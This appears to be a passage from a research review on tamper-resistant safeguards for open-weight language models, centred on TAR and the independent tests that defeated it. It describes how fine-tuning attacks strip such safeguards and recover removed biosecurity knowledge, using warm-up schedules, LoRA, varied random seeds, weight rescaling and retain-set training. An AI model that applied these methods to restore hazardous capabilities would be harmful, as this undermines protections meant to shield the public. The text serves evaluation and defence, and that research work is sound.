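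Tamirisa and colleagues accept that tamper resistance has no value if the model is no longer useful, and they dismissed their adaptation of SOPHON for that reason. TAR-Bio-v2 scores much higher than the SOPHON model on MMLU, but its accuracy on GSM8K is less than a tenth of the original model's.

Che and colleagues go further and call TAR's resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable", given how little general ability its models kept. That is a fair judgment of the models' usefulness, but the damage alone doesn't explain their resistance. Another method in the comparison, Gradient Difference, trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. It left a model about as incoherent as TAR's, with an MT-Bench score of 1.3. Yet their best tampering attack raised that model's WMDP-Bio score to 67%, compared with 36% for TAR.

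First-letter scoring also limits what the successful attacks prove. Qi and colleagues recovered WMDP-Bio accuracy, even with retain-set text alone, but a model that can again choose the correct letter out of four may still be unable to write useful instructions. The falling loss in their forget-set attack suggests that the model had regained some fluency on biology text, but a test of its written answers would better show whether it can write such instructions.

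The developers still answer that ability lost after an attack is the attacker's problem. This makes sense for an attacker, who gains little from a broken model. However, Tamirisa and colleagues found in early experiments that many rival safeguards left general accuracy high after an attack. They also admit that TAR could be harder to use in practice because of the risk to honest users whose data includes forget-set material.

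"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" bases its claim that benign fine-tuning works on economics questions in MMLU, which don't show whether the fine-tuned model could write a coherent paragraph about economics. The paper's admission also covers only people who fine-tune. A student who downloads TAR-Bio-v2 and asks it to define enzymes gets gibberish without having tampered with the model.

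## Later comparisons of many fine-tuning defenses

Later studies suggest that TAR's weakness to fine-tuning is typical of defenses added to a finished model. Researchers usually undid much of the protection when they searched for better attack settings or trained for longer. The clearest exception was an approach that keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models and searched for the most effective settings against each. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen defenses on paper. In a revised version, *A Few Steps Further*, they attacked six of them without changing the settings partway. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from training data and trained new models on the rest.

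| Study | Models attacked | Longest fine-tuning attack | TAR checkpoint included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 21, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights | 1,024 steps | Yes, but they don't say which |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 4, each with 6 defenses, 7 to 8 billion weights; also 4 more without defenses, up to 13 billion | 3,375 steps | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Their own, with 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps | No |

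### Searching for the best attack

Developers had been testing their defenses with different attacks, data and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested every model against the same nine kinds of tampering. Eight involve fine-tuning, either on harmful material or on harmless text that might weaken a safeguard by accident.

The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. A search program chose each trial's settings based on earlier results. In the revised version of the paper, the program could vary the learning rate by a factor of a thousand, as well as the number of steps, the schedule and the prompt format. The researchers then kept the most harmful result among the trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped by no more than 10%. This condition excludes attacks that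 leave the model too damaged to be useful.

The benchmark measures harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. A model scores high if it answers harmful requests and its answers are specific and convincing. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, whereas most of the TAR dispute is about knowledge of biology.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which TAR also starts from, averaged 0.77 over the malicious attacks and reached 0.88 after the worst one. When Hossain and colleagues used the same harmful data for LoRA and full-parameter training, LoRA was at least as effective on 14 of the 21 models, so TAR's vulnerability to LoRA attacks was not unusual.

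Five of the 21 models were defended versions of that Llama model, and the ranking of the defenses depends on which score one uses. Triplet, a defense that reorganizes how the model represents harmful requests internally, lowered the average by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.21, to about 0.67. (This doesn't fit the paper's statement that the worst case was above 0.77 for every model with more than a billion weights.)

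Hossain and colleagues nonetheless consider Triplet the leading defense, because it largely preserved the model's abilities. TAR lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 44% to 16% before any attack. Part of this loss was due to formatting, since the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When another language model graded the responses by their content, TAR's score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other released defenses achieved. CTRL and T-Vaccine, which the researchers applied themselves, also lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy, to about 8%.

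So was TAR resistant to these attacks, or just too damaged to give harmful answers? Probably some of both. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The other four defended models refused about as rarely as the undefended one. With a second automated judge, the average harmfulness score was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. If more frequent refusals were the only difference, TAR's score would be roughly

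0.76 × (0.62 / 0.90) = 0.52

The rest of the gap probably comes from worse answers, though this is only a rough estimate because the refusal rates come from a different judge.

These figures are hard to connect to the earlier dispute because Hossain and colleagues don't name the TAR checkpoint. They compare its loss of ability with the MMLU figures for the biosecurity model, but don't say that they tested that model. If they did, they measured refusals that its developers had never tried to protect. Hossain and colleagues' own copy of the TAR method did much worse, lowering the average harmfulness score only from 0.760 to 0.717 against the five attacks that TAR's developers had used on refusals.

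A result labelled "TAR" may come from a different version of the method. Hossain and colleagues describe one, from the code for T-Vaccine, in which the simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. It would be unfair to judge the original method by results from that version.

### How much did the search matter?

Hossain and colleagues search for settings because fixed ones may make only some defenses look stronger than they are. They don't publish a fixed-settings ranking for comparison, so readers can't tell how much the search changed the order.

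These comparisons do show that other choices in a test can matter a lot. When the researchers allowed attacks to lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by up to 20% instead of 10%, Triplet's harmfulness score rose by at least 10 points out of 100. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best LoRA attack's score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. AdamW remained the best choice when two more optimizers were added to the search, which mildly supports the decision of Qi and colleagues to use only AdamW.

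A search of 40 trials can test only the settings that the search program varies. The published list of these settings doesn't include the length of the warm-up, one of the two changes that made the attack on TAR-Bio-v2 reliable. TAR may therefore be more vulnerable in the worst case than TamperBench found.

### Letting the same attack run on

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens to a defense when the attacker keeps training without changing anything else. They first sorted fifteen defenses by how each is meant to stop an attacker. They call twelve of them anchoring defenses, which are meant to make harmful training ineffective. They call the other three self-destruction defenses, which let the harmful training work but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process.

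They class TAR as an anchoring defense and put it in a subgroup with the earlier method of Henderson and colleagues, because both train against simulated multi-step attacks. RepNoise is also an anchoring defense, but it works by removing useful structure from the model's internal representations.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses, but not TAR or RepNoise. Two of the six, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a single-step attack. The researchers applied each defense to four models and attacked each resulting model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. Every run used LoRA and went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. They saved the model at 21 points during each run and scored its harmfulness with StrongREJECT.

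Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372, but the smallest was 0.022, so the results ranged from almost no change to near-total failure of the defense. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data. The undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defenses had made practically no difference.

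Other combinations of defense and model were less uniform. These are also results at the highest learning rate:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 45.1% to 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 57.4% to 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 45.5% to 25.5% |
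| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 42.5% to 37.8% |

VAA, which gives extra protection to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily, was the only defense that withstood the fine-tuning attacks, and only on Zephyr, where it did so at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with much less general ability than the ordinary Zephyr, which scored 66.4%. The same combination of resistance and damage made TAR hard to judge. The ability score also comes from multiple-choice tests with first-letter scoring, which missed much of the damage to TAR's written answers.

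Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the defenses protecting the model only near its released weights. Some defenses make the model stable against small changes to its weights or internal representations, and others make it resist a short simulated attack. With enough training, the weights move out of the protected region. In most runs harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so the defenses often did little even to delay it.

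### Longer attacks and different attacks

The same explanation partly fits TAR. Its developers trained it against 64-step attacks, and in their corrected tests it resisted attacks consistently for about 500 steps but not always for 1,000. Its protection seems to extend some way beyond the length of the attacks used in training and then fail.

However, the two 5,000-step attacks in the developers' August tests failed, although they ran longer than any attack Zloczower and colleagues tried. This suggests that more training is not enough by itself. Qi and colleagues succeeded with far fewer steps by changing the learning-rate schedule.

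The choice of which attack to continue also matters. Zloczower and colleagues' standard attack used LoRA, a 337-step warm-up and a falling learning rate, all of which had featured in successful attacks on TAR. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when an attacker persists with sensible settings, and it might have turned out differently with the settings of the failed attacks on TAR. They also used only one random seed, which is a serious limitation because the TAR results varied so much between seeds.

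In the May 2026 version of the paper, the same team made a stronger change to the attack, training the model to keep its general abilities as well as to give harmful answers. They reported that this broke every defense they tested, and argued that earlier tests, including those of Qi and colleagues, had covered only routine variation in the fine-tuning setup. A defense can pass such tests and still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

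### Models that never read the material

All these defenses try to suppress something a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the text before training. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents. In one version of the filter, a second program then checked some of the flagged documents. The stronger version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

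To attack these models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens from WMDP's biosecurity forget set, in two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs. They report that the filtered models resisted the attacks for up to 10,000 steps and outperformed the other defenses they tested by more than a factor of ten.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and "delicate", and because earlier outside tests had found it weak against fine-tuning and damaging to the model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, and with a variant that adds adversarial training. They consider that variant similar to TAR, but testing it is not a substitute for testing TAR directly.

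Harmless fine-tuning clearly distinguished suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. The retain-set attack on TAR isn't an equivalent test because it used text that was largely about biology.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the attacker also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The researchers point out, however, that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model.

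A better attack might also have broken the filtered models sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. In a side experiment, they found that a warm-up made their attacks steadier and slightly more effective. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also cite a case in which other researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot.

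### What ignorance looks like on WMDP

The work on filtering also casts doubt on the 25% target that everyone had used for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. They also gave the answer options without the questions to three larger models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three models chose the right answer on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test.

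A model can therefore score well above 25% through test-taking skill. The filtered models were trained on little or none of the relevant text, yet they scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the full test, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. When the researchers removed the 405 easy questions, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered model scored 43.2%.

TAR-Bio-v2's score of 28.1% is lower than these models' scores on the full test. The comparison isn't exact, because TAR starts from a different and more capable model. But the lower score suggests that TAR stopped the model from using the clues in the answers, as well as making it ignorant of biology. This fits the wider damage that Qi and colleagues found.

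This also affects how to interpret the attack results. If an attacked TAR model scores 45%, the attack may have restored little more than the model's ability to take multiple-choice tests. Scores above 60%, like those in the attacks with new random seeds, are better evidence that the attack restored knowledge, because none of the three larger models scored that high without the questions. Even so, WMDP is only a proxy for dangerous ability.

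### Comparing attack budgets

O'Brien and colleagues collected the budgets from earlier fine-tuning attacks on dangerous biology knowledge. For TAR they list 500 steps, the figure from the developers' revised paper. The table below adds the 5,000-step attacks from August 2024, which they omit. The last column multiplies steps by batch size to give the number of examples processed. Some of these numbers are upper limits, because a team's longest run may not have used its largest batch.

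| Tests | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, February 2025 | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, August 2024 | 5,000 | 64 | 320,000 |

The number of steps is a poor measure for comparing attacks. Łucki and colleagues ran three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed less than a twentieth as many examples. One of the better results for TAR comes from the tests by Che and colleagues, where its biology score stayed fairly low after tampering. But according to the table, they never fine-tuned for more than 16 steps, well within the 64 simulated in TAR's training.

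The August attacks on TAR used twice as many examples as the attacks on the filtered models, but the examples were short. They would have had to average about 950 tokens each to match the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. More training also does not make up for poor attack settings.

Casper and colleagues wrote in an August 2026 review that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas the best result in outside tests is around several hundred steps. The review's authors include Dan Hendrycks, one of TAR's developers, and Peter Henderson, a co-author of the re-evaluation, so both sides of the TAR dispute are represented.

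The gap is probably real, but the comparison mixes units. At a batch size of 64, a 500-step attack uses 32,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. This ambiguity doesn't affect TAR, whose developers themselves went from 5,000 steps to about 500.

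These judgments aren't independent of each other either, because Stephen Casper co-wrote *TamperBench*, *Deep Ignorance* and the review, as well as the study by Che and colleagues. Zloczower and colleagues, a separate group, reached a similar conclusion about other defenses.

### What an attack costs

Even a defense that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may not hinder an attacker much. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, at 10,000 steps, each took about 17 hours on two high-end H200 chips. At a rental price of three dollars per chip per hour, each would cost around $100. At the same pace, 500 steps would take about 51 minutes.

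O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues are less sure how much of a barrier this is.

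The need to find data would protect a filtered model more than one like TAR-Bio-v2. An attacker has to teach the filtered model the missing facts and so needs a source for them, whereas fine-tuning on the retain set was enough to restore most of TAR-Bio-v2's biology score.

Casper and colleagues also point out that some safeguards fail without any fine-tuning, and in those cases the number of fine-tuning steps a model can withstand is a poor measure of its safety.

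It is unclear how the resources needed for these attacks change for larger models. None of the defended models in the three comparisons had more than about eight billion weights, and the filtered ones were weaker than other open models of their size. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, but a more capable model might need fewer examples to relearn what a defender had removed.

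## What the threat model stated and what it left open

TAR withstood some 1,000-step fine-tuning attacks and gave way to others of the same length. A claim such as "resists 1,000 steps" is therefore incomplete until someone says what kind of steps they are. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set out what a complete claim would have to contain. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.)

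### Defining resistance

Their definition starts from an attack protocol, which fixes the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling, such as the order of the data. For a released model with weights θ and a protocol A, resistance is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ denotes the weights after t steps, and L is the attacker's average loss on the attack data. E is the average over the attack's randomness, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as a success. If the average loss never gets that low, τ is infinite.

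The same model has a different τ for each attack. A developer who wants to promise resistance against a whole family of attacks therefore needs a number B that holds for the fastest of them:

B ≤ the smallest τ(θ; A) over all attacks A in the family

Rosati and colleagues call such a bound a certificate if the developer can calculate it from some property of the released model. Testing alone can't supply a certificate, because a successful attack shows only that the smallest τ is at most the number of steps it took, and failed attacks don't rule out a faster one that hasn't been tried.

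The formula averages the loss over runs, not the number of steps, which matters because TAR is so sensitive to random seeds. Suppose an attack brings the loss down to 1 in one run out of five and leaves it at 7 in the rest. The average is 5.8, so with a threshold of 2 the model counts as infinitely resistant, even though an attacker would need only five runs on average to succeed. Treating each seed as a separate attack in the family fixes this, because the smallest τ then comes from the attacker's best seed. But τ still counts only the steps in the successful run, so a limit on the attacker's total compute has to account for the failed runs separately.

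### Why removing knowledge guarantees so little

Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR hides knowledge instead of removing it. Rosati and colleagues prove that even a method that removed the knowledge would not necessarily be safe.

They use mutual information to measure what a model retains. It is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. One of their examples is a model with two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by ab. The input is 1 or −1, and the correct output is the input itself, so the attacker wants ab to equal 1 and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2.

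- **Released with a = 0 and b = 1.** The output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The gradient for a is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then perfect.
- **Released with a = 0 and b = 0.** The output is again always 0. Both gradients are zero too, so gradient descent never changes either weight.

The two releases behave identically and contain equally little information about the answer, but one recovers in a single step and the other never does. A guarantee based on mutual information alone has to hold for both, so it can't ensure that recovery takes more than one step.

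They also prove that the order of training can change recovery time without changing the information in the weights. In another one-weight model, a single harmful example has the label 1 or −1, and the safe examples pull the weight towards 0. With a step size of 0.5, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the harmful example comes last. If three safe examples follow it, the weight shrinks to 0.0625 or −0.0625. The weight's sign reveals the harmful label in both cases, but in the second case the attacker starts further from the goal.

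An attacker has a similar freedom with large models. Before fine-tuning, the attacker can scale some of a model's weights up and others down so that the changes cancel out and the outputs stay the same. This takes almost no compute, but it changes the gradients and the speed of the attack.

Rosati and colleagues tried such a rescaling on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. They fine-tuned on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, using plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. They also rescaled the unfiltered model to slow its fine-tuning, which raised its median time to 60% accuracy from 125 steps to 225. The filtered model without rescaling took 150 steps.

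They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one allows for rescaling, which goes further than their evidence. On questions held out of the attack, which are a better test of recovered knowledge, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, although that gap is uncertain with three seeds. The comparison also speeds up only the filtered model, whereas a worst-case comparison would speed up both. They also note that other optimizers need their own analysis.

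Still, the experiment shows that a number of steps can be a poor measure of resistance, since it can depend on how the developer happened to scale the weights.

### The August statement, line by line

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues described their attacker in a few sentences. The table compares that description with the 28 attacks they ran on the biosecurity model. It covers the parts of an attack that the formal definition requires and a few others that turned out to matter.

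| Part of the attack | Threat model | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unrestricted access to the weights | Unrestricted |
| How the weights change | Any direct modification | Fine-tuning only |
| Number of steps | "Reasonable" compute, such as 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 1,000, or 5,000 in two attacks |
| Upper limit on cost | Less than a significant fraction of the original training | Far below that |
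| Data | Not stated | Four kinds |
| Weights trained | Not stated | All of them, or LoRA in two attacks |
| Optimizer | Not stated | Four |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁵ |
| Schedule | Not stated | No warm-up, a 30-step warm-up, or repeated resets |
| Batch size | Not stated | Usually 64 |
| Random seed | Not stated | No deliberate variation |
| Number of tries | Not stated | One reported per attack |
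| Rescaling beforehand | Not stated | None |
| What counts as success | A low safety score, with no threshold | WMDP accuracy, compared with guessing |
| Usefulness afterwards | Not part of the attacker's goal | Not part of the score |

The text specifies the attacker's access and roughly indicates the compute. A reader can infer a range for many other settings from the tests, but the developers never said that the range was a limit. Neither the text nor the tests specify how many attempts an attacker may make.

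In February 2025 the developers changed two lines in the threat model. They wrote that they focus solely on attackers who fine-tune, and they changed their example of a reasonable limit to 500 steps. The threat model still did not specify the schedule, the learning rate or the number of tries.

The paper also uses three standards for success. The abstract says that adversaries "cannot" remove the safeguards, which is a claim about every attacker in scope. The definition of tamper resistance requires only good results across "a broad range of strong" attacks, and the main results table reports an average. The LoRA attacks contradict the abstract, but they are compatible with the definition and barely change the average. Someone relying on the definition could regard LoRA as an exception to work on later, while a security researcher relying on the abstract would regard it as a break.

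### The case that the technique failed

Most of the disagreement is about how to read the entries the threat model left blank. In security, an attacker can normally do whatever a threat model doesn't exclude. On that reading, the August statement clearly allowed an attacker with the weights to do anything with them that a limited amount of computing permits, including whatever the developers left unspecified.

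The attacks that broke TAR fell within its stated threat model. They were ordinary fine-tuning runs of 1,000 steps, at the bottom of the stated range. The gentler schedule used no more compute than the one it replaced, and LoRA used less. The developers could have foreseen these kinds of attack, and four of the attacks that succeeded in the re-evaluation were on their own list.

Qi and colleagues support this reading. They write that they kept their attacks strictly within the original threat models, and that they chose TAR and RepNoise because both "clearly define threat models" and specify what would count as failure. If their attacks stayed within those limits and still broke the defense, it is hard to attribute the failure to how the developers defined the threat model.

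The critics were inconsistent about what the threat models left unstated. In discussing LoRA, they advise that a threat model should say which tools an attacker may use, which suggests they thought TAR's did not. With RepNoise, they mostly stayed within the learning rates its developers had tested, even though its stated threat model did not include that range. With TAR, they kept a tested optimizer and peak learning rate but treated an untested warm-up schedule as fair. It would be hard to justify holding attackers to tested learning rates while letting them use an untested warm-up.

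Qi and colleagues say the method may still raise attackers' costs in some cases and that later versions may be more durable.

### The case that the threat model was underspecified

On the opposite reading, the August claim was too incomplete to be a test of the technique. A step count doesn't bound an attack, because even with the batch size fixed, runs of equal length on the same checkpoint ended anywhere between guessing and nearly full recovery, depending on the schedule and the seed. If the unstated settings decide the result, "resists 5,000 steps" is too vague to be true or false of a model.

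On this view, TAR does resist particular attacks. When the developers repeated their tests with properly shuffled data, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in nearly all of them, whereas earlier safeguards failed against most of the same attacks. In the terms of the formal definition, the developers had evidence about individual protocols but mistakenly made a claim about a family of protocols that they had never described.

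The 500-step claim is also underspecified. TAR's resistance to LoRA and to some learning rates was still uneven at that length. None of the developers' 26 attacks in February had a warm-up longer than 30 steps, and Qi and colleagues ran their 100-step warm-up as part of a 1,000-step attack. It is therefore unclear whether the 500-step claim would hold under a 100-step warm-up, the schedule that most undermined the original claim.

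The developers also arrived at 500 by looking at where their results began to vary. That is an honest way to describe a set of experiments, but the figure is a finding about those attacks, and testing it as a prediction would require new, independently chosen ones.

The narrower claim also fails a simple check. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) repeats advice from research on adversarial examples to check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't make it more successful, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For TAR, doubling the attack from 500 to 1,000 steps brings it into the range where some runs succeed.

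### Was the evidence too weak for either claim?

A third possibility is that the August evaluation could not have supported any claim about TAR, however carefully worded. Even a claim of resistance to only the 28 listed attacks, with every setting specified except the seed, would have been wrong, because some of those attacks succeed when the data arrive in a different order. The developers could not have noticed this while their software kept repeating the same orders. A better threat model would have covered seeds, but the developers would also have needed working code to test them.

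This is a serious objection to blaming the specification alone, but it applies more to the good results than to the bad ones. One successful attack refutes a claim that attackers "cannot" remove a safeguard, so the re-evaluation didn't need to be large.

Qi and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attacks on one TAR checkpoint, in one domain, with one optimizer and one peak learning rate. They showed that TAR-Bio-v2 can be broken and gave a plausible explanation, but it would take a much larger study to show that the technique can't be made to work. A model trained against warm-ups and LoRA might do better or might have some other weakness, and their experiments can't show which.

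### What safes have that models lack

Qi and colleagues use the TL-15 rating for safes as their example of a properly limited claim. The rating covers a burglar with specified tools and 15 minutes to use them, so a buyer who expects a burglar to have an hour knows to look for a stronger safe.

A comparable rating for TAR might cover 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW, at two named learning rates and with a warm-up of at most 30 steps. Both developers and outsiders could test that claim, but it is unclear whether it would help anyone decide whether to release a model.

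The limits in a safe's rating are useful because they correspond to limits on burglars. Heavy tools are hard to carry and noisy to use, and a burglar who stays too long may meet a guard, since the owner can have the building checked every 15 minutes. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. The attacker can start again from an undamaged copy after each failure and can change the learning-rate schedule freely. Readers would learn from a limit on schedules what the developers had tested, but no attacker would have to keep to it.

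It seems more sensible for a threat model to limit only what attackers find hard to obtain, and to let them choose everything else. Compute could be limited, provided that the limit covers all runs together, and hazardous training data may be another candidate. A useful claim would then be something like "no schedule, seed or choice of weights recovers the knowledge with less than this much compute". That is much harder to establish than resistance to a list of attacks, but it is closer to what a developer deciding on a release needs to know.

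A limit on schedules could still be meaningful in other contexts. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can choose the schedule for them. The limit would also cover most honest users, who tend to use common settings.

### Adaptive attacks and the rules for testing

Earlier defenses against adversarial examples repeatedly looked strong against a fixed attack and then failed against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defense. Athalye and co-authors documented the problem in 2018, and Tramèr and co-authors returned to it in 2020. Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers and on the TAR re-evaluation, so it isn't surprising that the re-evaluation applied the same standard. The gentler schedule was an adaptive attack, since the researchers designed it after examining how TAR disrupted training. TAR also failed when they reran the developers' attacks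 with new seeds, which is more worrying than most of the earlier failures because those reruns weren't adaptive.

Qi and colleagues turn these lessons into a checklist for people who develop or evaluate defenses:

1. Repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result.
2. Use attack code that many people already use and have tested.
3. Either limit the threat model to attacks the defense can reliably handle, or search thoroughly through everything the threat model allows. For fine-tuning, that includes the data, learning rate, warm-up, number of steps and choice of weights.
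4. Run a wide range of common tests for side effects, both on the model's usefulness and on its other safety behavior.
5. Be careful about claiming that a model has unlearned something. Change the prompt format, and fine-tune on unrelated data, to see whether the knowledge comes back.

They also ask for attacks built specifically against the defense, so following the checklist with standard attacks isn't enough. The work on rescaling suggests a further requirement to report the scaling of the released weights, the parts of the model that the attacker trains, the optimizer and the budget for trying out settings, as Rosati and colleagues recommend.

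The third rule is the most demanding. Even a modest search over four datasets, three learning rates, three schedules and a choice between LoRA and full-parameter training has 72 combinations, or 360 runs with five seeds each. At about 8×10¹⁷ operations per run, close to what the 1,000-step attacks on the forget set used, the total is around 2.9×10²⁰ operations. That is roughly seven times the compute for all the simulated attack steps in TAR's training, and the search would still cover only one optimizer and one batch size. An academic team may not have enough compute for this, in which case it would have to make a smaller claim to follow the rule.

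The fifth rule guards against mistaking hidden knowledge for missing knowledge. A model that passed both of the rule's tests would be better evidence that knowledge had been removed than TAR-Bio-v2 was. However, the two-weight example shows that a model can completely lack the information and still recover it in one step.
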